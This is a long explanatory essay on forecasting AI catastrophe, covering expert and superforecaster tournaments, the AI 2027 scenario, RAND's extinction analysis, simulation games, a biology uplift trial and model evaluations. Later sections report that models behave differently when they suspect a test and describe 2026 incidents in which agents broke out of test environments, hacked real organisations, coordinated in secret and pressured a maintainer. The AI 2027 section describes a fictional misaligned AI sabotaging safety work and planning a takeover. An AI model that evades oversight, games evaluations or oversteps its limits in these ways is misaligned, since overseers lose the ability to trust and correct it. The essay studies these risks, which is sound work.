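The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, tried to combine subject expertise with forecasting skill in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. According to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the tournament pitted 80 subject experts against 89 *superforecasters*, people chosen for their unusually accurate records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Of the 80 experts, 32 specialized in AI, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear weapons, 9 in climate and 15 in threats to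 humanity in general.

The experts and superforecasters first made forecasts alone, then in teams of their own kind, and then in mixed teams. Finally, each team read another team's reasoning before its members gave their last estimates. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* summarises the hope behind this design, which was that experts would bring knowledge, superforecasters would bring judgment, and cash prizes would encourage both groups to be accurate.

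Prizes for accuracy work only if someone eventually learns the answer, and no one could collect a prize for correctly predicting human extinction. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposed rewarding people for predicting what other forecasters will say. A superforecaster can earn money by correctly estimating the experts' median forecast, which requires understanding how the experts think. The method encourages each group to take the other's views seriously, but if both groups share a mistake, forecasters can earn money by predicting that mistake.

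The tournament counted an event as a catastrophe if it killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and as extinction if it left fewer than 5,000 people alive. These were the median probabilities by 2100:

| Cause | Catastrophe: experts | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Extinction: experts | Extinction: superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12% | 2.1% | 3% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear war | 8% | 4% | 0.55% | 0.074% |
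| Engineered pathogens | 3% | 0.8% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Any cause | 20% | 9% | 6% | 1% |

The groups came closest on nuclear catastrophe, where the experts' estimate was twice the superforecasters'. For extinction from engineered pathogens, the experts' estimate was a hundred times higher. This roughly fits the idea that people agree more when they have some history to reason from. The superforecasters also ranked the dangers differently from Ord. They thought nuclear war was about seven times as likely as an engineered pathogen to cause extinction, whereas he thought nuclear war was 30 times less likely than an engineered pathogen to cause an existential catastrophe, which also includes permanent collapse.

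Generalists in the tournament gave a higher median estimate of the risk of AI extinction than AI experts did. The journal version of the researcher survey, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, lists the tournament's medians as 4.75 per cent for generalists, 3 per cent for AI experts and 2 per cent for nuclear and biological experts. These figures are rough because each group was small, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the AI experts' median runs from 0.49 to 10 per cent. Estimates also varied widely within the groups. Seven participants put the risk at exactly zero. Among the others, even without the lowest and highest 5 per cent of answers, estimates ranged from less than one in a million to 37 per cent.

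The organisers recruited experts partly through groups that work on existential risk and partly through blogs and Twitter. About 42 per cent of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. Effective altruists have worried about AI for longer than most people, so some of the gap between the two groups may reflect their social circles more than their expertise.

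### Why argument changed so little

After four months, neither side had moved the other's views much. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) find this less puzzling if participants were looking for evidence to confirm what they already believed than if they were calmly weighing clues about a distant future. Confirming existing beliefs is easier when no result will ever prove them wrong. As evidence, they note that the people most concerned about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how high other participants' long-run forecasts would be.

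That evidence also fits another explanation. A person who sincerely expects AI to be harmless for 20 years and very dangerous afterwards would make ordinary short-range forecasts and extreme long-range ones. The overestimates are harder to explain this way, since they suggest that the concerned participants hadn't fully understood the other side.

Some of the reasons were more mundane. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Participants recall being tired by the time the two groups met and having to argue in written comment threads, where few people find it easy to change their minds.

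The Forecasting Research Institute later tried again with 22 people chosen because they disagreed about the risk from AI. The concerned group, all experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 per cent. This time the participants looked for *cruxes*, questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their beliefs the most.

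Good cruxes are hard to find, especially for sceptics. Suppose a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.12 per cent gives some alarming milestone a 10 per cent chance of happening by 2030, and would raise her estimate to 1 per cent if it did. Her current estimate must equal the probability-weighted average of her two possible later estimates, so she should drop to about 0.02 per cent if the milestone doesn't happen. Either way she stays far from the other side's 20 per cent, and only an event she considers almost impossible could bring her close to it.

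### How the near-term forecasts turned out

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the institute reported the scores in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Both groups had underestimated AI. The table shows the probability each had given to the progress that actually happened:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
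|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts did better on all four questions. On the Olympiad question, they gave the outcome nearly four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Rapid improvement in language models lay behind all four outcomes, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four independent ones. Multiplying the probability ratios for the four questions, which gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, therefore overstates the evidence for the experts.

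The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median expert had expected $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the experts had forecast 0.60 million and the superforecasters 0.32 million. Specialists may simply tend to expect fast change in their own field, which would make their forecasts more accurate only when the field does change quickly.

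Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. Yet the typical individual did not beat a formula that assumed nothing would change, or one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, which supports combining forecasts.

Combining forecasts helps because people make different mistakes, so it helps much less when they all draw on the same source. Kauk put the first of Grace's extinction questions to 241 language models, and their answers clustered around a median of 10 per cent. Experts, surveys or forecasters were mentioned in 18 per cent of the models' explanations, and he concludes that the models were probably repeating what people had already written. Human respondents who have read about earlier surveys may be doing some of this too.

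The organisers had hoped that the short-range scores would show whose long-range forecasts to trust, but the most accurate participants were neither more nor less worried about extinction than the least accurate. The test was weak, with only 38 questions on a handful of topics, so forecasting skill may still matter over long periods. Even so, the superforecasters' track record doesn't give their extinction forecasts the extra credibility it seemed to. Their poor results on AI progress also count somewhat against any of their low estimates that assumed slow progress.

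The superforecasters gave humanity a 99.62 per cent chance of avoiding extinction from AI by 2100, and the AI experts gave it 97 per cent. These forecasts are so close that humanity's survival to 2100 would be little help in judging which group was more credible. Someone who had found them equally credible beforehand should then favour the superforecasters by only 50.7 to 49.3.

### A panel with monthly questions

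In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), with 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy. The institute surveys them roughly once a month, mostly on questions whose answers will be known soon, so it should be able to see which experts are accurate and how quickly they change their minds.

Such numbers are easy to misreport, as one early result shows. *Introducing LEAP* originally reported that the average expert saw a 23 per cent chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, with AI that writes prize-worthy novels and compresses years of research into days or weeks, and a 28 per cent chance of slow progress. The experts had actually predicted what share of the panel would, in 2030, pick each scenario as the closest match to reality. An expert who was certain that rapid progress wouldn't happen could still answer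 23 per cent if she expected that share of her colleagues to disagree. The institute corrected the wording in its report after a critic pointed this out.

### Whether the risk is low

A large share of the experts surveyed do not think the probability of an AI catastrophe is low in any ordinary sense, although many writers describe it as a low-probability event with enormous consequences. Five per cent is 1 in 20, and the mean answer of 16.2 per cent is about 1 in 6. Nearly half of the researchers who answered the same question said 10 per cent or more, and people would not normally call a surgical operation low-risk if it killed one patient in ten.

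Other well-informed people give far lower estimates. The superforecasters' figure was 0.38 per cent, or about 1 in 260. Thorstad's was one in five million, and Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, considers the probability effectively zero. Even a 1 in 260 chance is not negligible when the event would kill more than eight billion people, because the expected death toll is over 30 million. At one in five million, the expected toll is about 1,600.

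None of these methods can show which figure is right. The surveys show that worry about AI extends well beyond a few activists, because researchers who had barely considered the subject gave the same median as everyone else. They are much weaker evidence that the true risk is near 5 per cent. Anyone who calls AI catastrophe a "low-probability, high-impact" risk sides with the sceptics in an open dispute, perhaps without meaning to.

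## Written scenarios and simulation exercises

A *scenario* is a sequence of events that could happen, such as the steps leading to a disaster, told in enough detail for readers to judge whether each step follows from the last. Scenario writers often do not say how likely the sequence is. A *forecast* attaches a probability to a claim, such as a 10 per cent chance that some event happens by 2030. A researcher who answers "5 per cent" in a survey need not have any particular disaster in mind.

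### Why detail makes a story less likely but more believable

Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that an AI system will black out a large country within ten years. To make the event more concrete, a writer adds that thieves stole the system from an American company, which would be true of 30 per cent of such blackouts, and that it struck during a cold spell, which would be true of 25 per cent of that 30 per cent. The chance of the whole story is 2 per cent × 0.3 × 0.25, or 0.15 per cent. That is about 13 times less likely than a blackout with or without those details, because most blackouts wouldn't match the story.

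But the theft explains who was behind the attack and the cold explains why people died, so the longer version is easier to believe. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found this effect even among professional forecasters. In 1982 they asked one group how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the next year. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland together with a suspension of relations. The two events together can't be more likely than a suspension, because they include one. But the geometric mean of the answers was 0.47 per cent when the question mentioned the invasion and 0.14 per cent when it didn't.

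Perhaps the people who were asked the question without the added detail hadn't thought of an invasion. If so, the detail also helped those who saw it, by suggesting a possible cause they might have overlooked. A reader who finds a scenario plausible may have good reason to raise her estimate of the general danger, even though those exact events will almost certainly not happen.

The opposite mistake is to make a story too ordinary. The forecaster Eli Lifland gives an example in the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (Filan, 2026). If something extraordinary has a 3 per cent chance of happening each month, a writer who always picks the most likely outcome for the month would describe 33 quiet months in a row, although the chance of at least one extraordinary event in that time is 63 per cent.

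### The story told in *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues wrote *AI 2027* (2025), the best-known AI scenario, to replace vague talk of AI takeover with a month-by-month account that people could check. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research. By early 2026 its algorithms are improving 50 per cent faster than they would without AI help. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal a model called Agent-2, which brings China much closer to OpenBrain. A month later Agent-3 can do any coding task better than the best human programmers, and OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it.

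Agent-4 arrives in September. It is better at AI research than any human, but it is misaligned. Its training rewarded success at tasks and could rarely distinguish honest claims from ones that only looked honest. It now plans to build a successor that serves Agent-4's goals. OpenBrain's safety researchers find only circumstantial evidence of the misalignment. For example, copies of Agent-4 do better at some safety work when the researchers add random noise to them, possibly because the noise disrupts deliberate sabotage.

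An employee leaks the evidence, and a committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to continue. If it does, AI far beyond human ability arrives in December 2027. AI systems then spend two years building factories and robots, and in 2030 they kill nearly everyone with a biological weapon. In the other ending, the committee chooses to slow down, and the company switches to a safer design that turns out to work.

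Lifland says the team tried for a while to write a happy ending that did not depend on solving the problem within a few months, but couldn't find political assumptions that seemed realistic. Such a path may still exist, and a critic could try to describe one. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, did not recommend either ending. It published its preferred course in July 2026 as *AI 2040: Plan A*.

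The authors considered many of the details unlikely. Lifland recalls putting the probability that AI systems would have the particular goals described in the scenario at perhaps 10 or 20 per cent, and he thinks the chance that misaligned AI would kill everyone is below 50 per cent.

### Where the dates came from

Kokotajlo and colleagues based the year 2027 partly on measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A model's *time horizon* is how long skilled people take to do the tasks that the model can complete with a given reliability. Horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and about every four months after that. Kokotajlo and colleagues also gave a lot of weight to the possibility that each doubling would take less time than the one before.

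A simplified version shows how much depends on whether the doublings speed up. A system that can do one-hour tasks needs 11 doublings to reach tasks of about 2,000 hours, or a working year. If each doubling takes four months, that takes 44 months. If the first takes four months and each one after that takes 10 per cent less time than the last, it takes about 27 months. At that rate, infinitely many doublings would fit into 40 months, so the length of task the system can do would become infinite at month 40. This would happen in the same month even if the system could do only one-minute tasks today.

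Lifland defends the upward curve by arguing that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have no finite horizon. That is a good reason to expect the curve to bend eventually, but it doesn't show when. He chose the timing partly from his own sense of how much harder a 500-year task is than a 100-year one. In 2025 the pseudonymous blogger titotal published a long critique of the model and noticed that a graph the team had promoted did not show the model's typical output. The team accepted this and some of the other objections, and corrected the graph.

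Their later model has 33 parameters. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that changing just the parameter that controls how quickly the doublings shorten could move the date of automated coding from 2028 to 2049.

The scenario also depends on an estimate of how long it would take to get from automated coding to superintelligence. For each stage, the team guessed how long human researchers would need on their own, then shortened that time to account for help from AI. A stage that would take people ten years takes 2.4 months if AI makes research 50 times faster, as it does in the story by September 2027, but two years if AI makes it only five times faster.

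### Revisions and results up to late 2026

The year in the title of *AI 2027* was the one the team thought most likely, though many readers took it to mean that the team was confident about 2027. Someone who gives 2027 a 20 per cent chance and the next three years 15, 12 and 10 per cent also thinks 2027 the most likely year, but doesn't reach even odds until 2030. At publication, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that matches top experts at virtually every mental task was 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, complain that newspapers compared the old most likely year with a new median, which made the change in forecasts look bigger than it was.

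By January 2026, the medians had moved later, to the end of 2030 for Kokotajlo and the start of 2035 for Lifland. They then began to move earlier again. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's date for the "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is when an AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write software.

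In August 2026 the team added a method based on *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo estimates that AI now makes programmers twice as fast, that the gain (uplift minus 1) doubles every five months, and that the automated coder needs an uplift of 20. On these estimates, the gain must grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 21 months and puts the automated coder in May 2028.

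The result depends on the uplift, which nobody has measured well. Anthropic's staff estimate theirs at about 4, which would bring the date forward to September 2027. The lowest figure in a METR study was 1.04, which would push the date back to 2030, though METR thinks its result was too low. Two other methods, based on time horizons and company revenue, gave dates close to the original. Kokotajlo finds this agreement encouraging, but the same few people chose the inputs for all three methods, and they acknowledge that they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views.

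The nearer predictions in *AI 2027* have done fairly well. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that measurable progress in 2025 went at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. At that pace, the world would reach the stage predicted for the start of 2027 in December 2027, 32 months after the scenario came out rather than 21. By August 2026 they had raised the figure to between 70 and 90 per cent.

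| Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
| 85% on a test of fixing real software bugs by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company earning $18 billion a year by late 2025 | About $20 billion |
| Leading American company 3–9 months ahead of its rivals | 0–2 months |
| China's best models about six months behind | About seven months, by one index |
| China merges its AI projects by mid-2026 | No sign of it by August 2026 |

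One of the graders later wrote in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts that revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario.

The overall grade depends on how the graders weight the predictions. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions for 2025 were about computing power, and counting all 15 equally would have raised the result from about 65 to 75 per cent. *AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality*, an outsider's project, rates each prediction separately but uses the team's own grades as one of its reference points.

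The predictions tested so far are the least distinctive. Kokotajlo and colleagues based their account of 2025 and 2026 largely on extending existing trends, and warned that what followed was much less certain. The runaway acceleration, the secret goals and the takeover all come in 2027 or later. Their good record of predicting revenue is some evidence that they understand the AI industry, but hardly any evidence that Agent-4 would turn against its makers.

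### Losing control slowly

*AI 2027*, with its villain and point of no return, depicts what the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls *decisive* AI risk, in which an advanced system causes a sudden and overwhelming catastrophe. She contrasts this with *accumulative* risk, in which many smaller harms, such as manipulation, surveillance, cyberattacks and economic disruption, reinforce one another and gradually weaken a society until it collapses after an event it would once have survived. The outcome may be just as bad, even if no single AI system is powerful enough to cause it.

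*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a related danger. It argues that economies and governments serve people partly because firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does more of the work, this dependence weakens. A state that raises most of its money by taxing AI companies has less reason to educate its citizens or fear a strike. The companies can also use their wealth to shape laws and culture, making it harder for citizens to reverse the process. This can happen without anyone planning it, since each step can look sensible. For example, a firm that keeps slower human managers may lose to one that replaces them with AI.

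An obvious reply is that people would still have votes and property, and could use AI to defend their interests. Oil states offer a rough comparison. Many governments that rely on oil money are barely accountable to their people, but Norway was a well-established democracy when it found oil and remained one. Other things besides dependence on citizens evidently help keep a government accountable, though Norway's citizens never became economically unnecessary.

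The fast and slow routes overlap. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, officials hand decisions to AI systems for years before the attack because the systems are so useful. But slow accounts contain few dated predictions, so nobody can grade them as Lifland and Kokotajlo graded theirs. Gradual disempowerment could be under way for a long time before anyone could tell it apart from ordinary economic change.

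### RAND's search for a route to extinction

In a study published in 2025, three researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, started from human extinction and worked backwards to how AI might cause it. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, who led the study, explains that the team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to refute it. They asked only whether an AI system could kill everyone using nuclear weapons, disease or climate change, not whether it would try.

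They concluded that nuclear weapons would probably not be enough. Even if an AI system launched all of the world's 12,000-plus warheads, the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid that wiped out the dinosaurs, and the fallout could not cover all usable farmland.

Disease was a plausible but very demanding route to extinction. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. To leave only 5,000, it would have to kill about 99.99994 per cent. The team thought that a combination of pathogens could come close to killing everyone it reached, but the AI system would still have to find and kill the communities that had isolated themselves.

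Ordinary global warming would also leave some habitable places, if only near the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for centuries. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the world's annual plastic production, could make the whole planet uninhabitable. An AI system would have to get them manufactured without international monitors noticing.

To carry out any of these plans, the system would need four things: the aim of causing extinction, control of the necessary physical equipment, the ability to win human help and hide its actions, and the ability to keep operating after society collapsed. The list is useful because a defender only has to deny the system one of the four. For instance, tighter control of the most potent greenhouse gases would help no matter how likely an attack is.

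The RAND study is less reassuring about methods it did not examine, because its three researchers could not list every weapon that a system more capable than themselves might invent. It also covers only extinction. If a million people survived under permanent AI rule, that outcome would fall outside the study's scope, although it would be an existential catastrophe by most definitions.

### Games with several players

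Players in a simulation exercise can surprise one another, unlike the characters in a written scenario, whose writer decides everything they do. In Intelligence Rising, a game developed by researchers at Cambridge and elsewhere, teams control governments, such as those of the United States and China, and leading technology companies. Players include officials, company staff, researchers and students. Each round, teams choose policies and decide what research to fund, and they can negotiate or act in secret. Facilitators then work out the results, partly by rolling dice.

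Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and two colleagues reported on 43 games over four years in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024). Races between teams repeatedly made the simulated world less stable. Players often reached international agreements but had trouble making them last. Hacking mattered a great deal because a stolen model could erase a lead. Unexpected crises could also change the course of a game.

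Those observations come from the facilitators' experience and can't be turned into probabilities. As with computer models, the share of runs that end in catastrophe depends on the designers' choices, such as how quickly AI improves and how many resources safety work requires. Players also know that the exercise is about dangerous AI, and they may gamble more freely when nobody can get hurt. But the exercises can still reveal real problems, even if they can't show how often those problems would arise. For example, a player may sign an agreement to limit AI and then realise that she can't check whether her rivals are keeping it.

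In ParEvo, a method devised by the evaluation specialist Rick Davies, participants build a set of stories together online, without teams or a winner. The organiser writes an opening paragraph, and each participant anonymously adds a paragraph about what happens next. In each later round, every participant chooses one of the existing stories and extends it. Stories that several people extend split into branches, and those that nobody extends die out. Davies modelled the method on evolution, with participants' choices taking the place of natural selection. Researchers at CSER have worked with him to apply it to global catastrophic risks.

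With ten participants and five rounds, the group writes 50 paragraphs, and ten stories survive to the end. The abandoned stories show which possibilities the group raised and then ignored. A story's survival is weak evidence that it is likely, since people may extend a story because it is exciting or because they wrote part of it. Participants therefore judge afterwards how likely and how desirable each story is. If a group has spent most of its effort on futures it considers improbable, or has abandoned the one it considers most likely, it can rerun the exercise from that point.

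## Trials, model tests and incidents

Researchers can already test some steps in the AI scenarios. They can't observe an AI system causing a pandemic, but they can find out whether today's models help a beginner with laboratory work. They can also check whether AI *agents*, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, stay within the limits people set for them. Each result covers only one of many steps in a scenario, and only the models that existed at the time.

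### Beginners in a real laboratory

AI models score very well on written biology tests, sometimes better than experts, but these tests don't measure whether someone new to laboratory work could use the models' advice on living cells. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of relevant experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked.

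For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory for four hours a day. Their five tasks imitated building a virus from its genetic sequence, and they used a type of virus not known to cause disease. They practised measuring small volumes of liquid, then tried to grow human cells, assemble DNA, produce the virus and measure RNA. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how, and the list of available materials included some that were useless. The models ran without their usual safety filters, and the staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

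The main measure was the share of people who completed the three central tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Central tasks: researchers' planning assumption | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Central tasks: forecast by experts and superforecasters | 27% | 12% |
| Central tasks: result | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Growing cells: result | 68.8% | 55.3% |

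Four people with AI and five without it finished all three tasks. The trial therefore provided no evidence that AI helped beginners complete the work, but nine successes are too few to rule out a benefit. At the internet group's success rate, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds of success only about 36 per cent of the time.

The secondary results suggest that AI helped a little. The AI group's advantage in growing cells fell just short of statistical significance. It was significant among people who attended nearly every session. But the researchers tested four tasks separately, and chance alone would produce at least one result that strong about 10 per cent of the time. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range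 of 0.74 to 2.6.

Even the top of that range applies only to beginners using mid-2025 models. Those models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and beginners were unlikely to notice. A trained biologist might have caught the mistakes, and a later model might not make them. Practice with AI could also matter, since 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work to a model. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

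The trial also left out some obstacles, since a real attacker would have to find a laboratory, obtain materials and join the separate steps into one project. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. They published it six months after the last session, and by December 2026 the models they tested were well over a year old.

### How developers turn tests into risk judgments

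AI companies need results before each release, so they rely mostly on quicker tests. They also set *capability thresholds*, levels of ability that call for stronger protection. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons, which it describes in its report on the model Claude Mythos 5.1. A model at the lower threshold, CB-1, could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known weapon. A model at the higher threshold, CB-2, could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

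Anthropic's report on an earlier model, Mythos Preview, lists three kinds of test: specialists probing the model, trials that measure how much it helps people, and automated tasks. Failing an easy task is more informative than passing one. A model that fails is unlikely to manage the harder work of making a weapon, but the Boston trial showed that written answers can be a poor guide to results in the lab. Once models start passing, the company has to rely more on judgment. Anthropic placed Mythos 5 below CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

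In November 2026 Anthropic judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher threshold either. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance. Such a jump could happen on a project that has ten steps and fails if any one goes wrong. A model that gets each step right 80 per cent of the time completes the project 11 per cent of the time. If a new version gets each step right 95 per cent of the time, the completion rate rises to 60 per cent. A developer who tested only single steps would see moderate progress and could miss that the completion rate had risen more than fivefold.

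A developer can allow for this by acting before a model crosses the line. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* notes that Anthropic introduced protections against both kinds of weapon for Mythos 5, although it thought the model had reached only CB-1. The article proposes formal warning levels between the two. Thresholds sometimes change what companies release. OpenAI said in September 2026 that its Astra model had reached the "critical" level in cybersecurity, and Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that the company would at first limit the model's strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers. In both cases, the company that wrote the threshold also decided whether its own product had reached it.

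### Models that suspect a test

These judgments assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, has reason to doubt this. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. In 96 per cent of runs in one AISI test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

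Tests could greatly underestimate harm if a model behaves better when it suspects a test, although considering that possibility is not the same as believing it. Suppose a model would do something harmful in 10 per cent of real tasks but behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test. If it is suspicious in 960 of 1,000 test runs, about four of the other 40 will show harm. The tester would report a rate of 0.4 per cent, one twenty-fifth of the real rate.

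Measurements of the real effect differ, even in its direction. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it to cheat. It cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent after peralice added a line describing the task as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 per cent of runs without it and 53 per cent with it. The study took a couple of days and used a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

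*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study from OpenAI, found that all six models tested behaved worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling an agent that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose moved the results in opposite directions. Perhaps an agent that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence will ignore a warning it would otherwise obey.

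Developers have to measure how test awareness affects each model, because no single standard adjustment corrects for it in all of them. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic hasn't done this for Mythos 5.2. The company reported that awareness of being tested shaped a choice in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts, but gave little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

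### The agent incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents taking cybersecurity tests attacked real people and organisations several times. In July, agents at OpenAI broke out of an isolated test environment and got into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes agents coordinating the attack for days on an unauthorised message board.

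The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that a team at OpenAI saw models reaching the internet from their test environment in late May, and that an alert in June did not stop the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI also found evidence that its training may have accidentally reinforced some of the behaviour.

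Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) how Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open. One model, Mythos 5, published malicious software that 15 real systems installed, and then got into a security company's database. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January.

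At first Anthropic called these incidents closer to operational failures than to misalignment in the models themselves, because it believed the models' statements that they were in a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in September. When its researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model usually attacked anyway, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now blames biased reasoning and recklessness as well as the open connection. It also admits that its pre-release checks had not detected misalignment this severe. This is direct evidence of the weakness that Mowshowitz and others suspected in such tests, though here the checks missed bad behaviour rather than a dangerous ability.

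During a July 2026 incident at UK AISI, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and pressured the project's maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in simulations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model reasons that nothing is real. Good behaviour from a model that suspects this deserves less weight, because the suspicion may have caused it.

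These cases can't be used to estimate a general rate of misbehaviour. The three incidents Anthropic first reported involved six of its 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of AISI's 43 runs, or about 1 in 5. Internet access probably explains much of the difference, since AISI had deliberately allowed it, while most of Anthropic's runs may have had no open connection. In every case, people had also told the models to hack something and had switched off safeguards that are in place for ordinary users.

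Thorstad dismissed earlier examples of AI systems going wrong because the systems were very simple, but the systems in these incidents are not. Still, the incidents are far less serious than the fourth step in Carlsmith's argument, in which AI systems seek power and cause over a trillion dollars of damage. Anthropic found no sign that its models had any goal beyond the exercise or tried to hide what they did.

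Hall reports in *AI researcher Jacob Coxon quit, fearing extinction* that some researchers see the break-ins as early signs of a catastrophe, while security specialists see a familiar kind of problem. Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits thinks better security practice may be a more achievable first step. He is surely right about Anthropic's incidents, which a properly closed connection would have prevented. His view is less reassuring about OpenAI's incidents, where the agents got through the isolation.

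Newer models may also behave better. When Anthropic simulated the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two later models did so about 30 per cent of the time. But the later models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the company is cautious about what they would do on the real internet.

### Findings too dangerous to publish

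Anthropic released the record of the Mythos 5 attack so that others could check its analysis. Some evidence is too dangerous to release because it poses an *information hazard*, a risk of harm from spreading true information, such as how to make a weapon.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. The companies had told the US government and restricted access to the findings. They decided not to publish their methods and did not name the affected algorithms.

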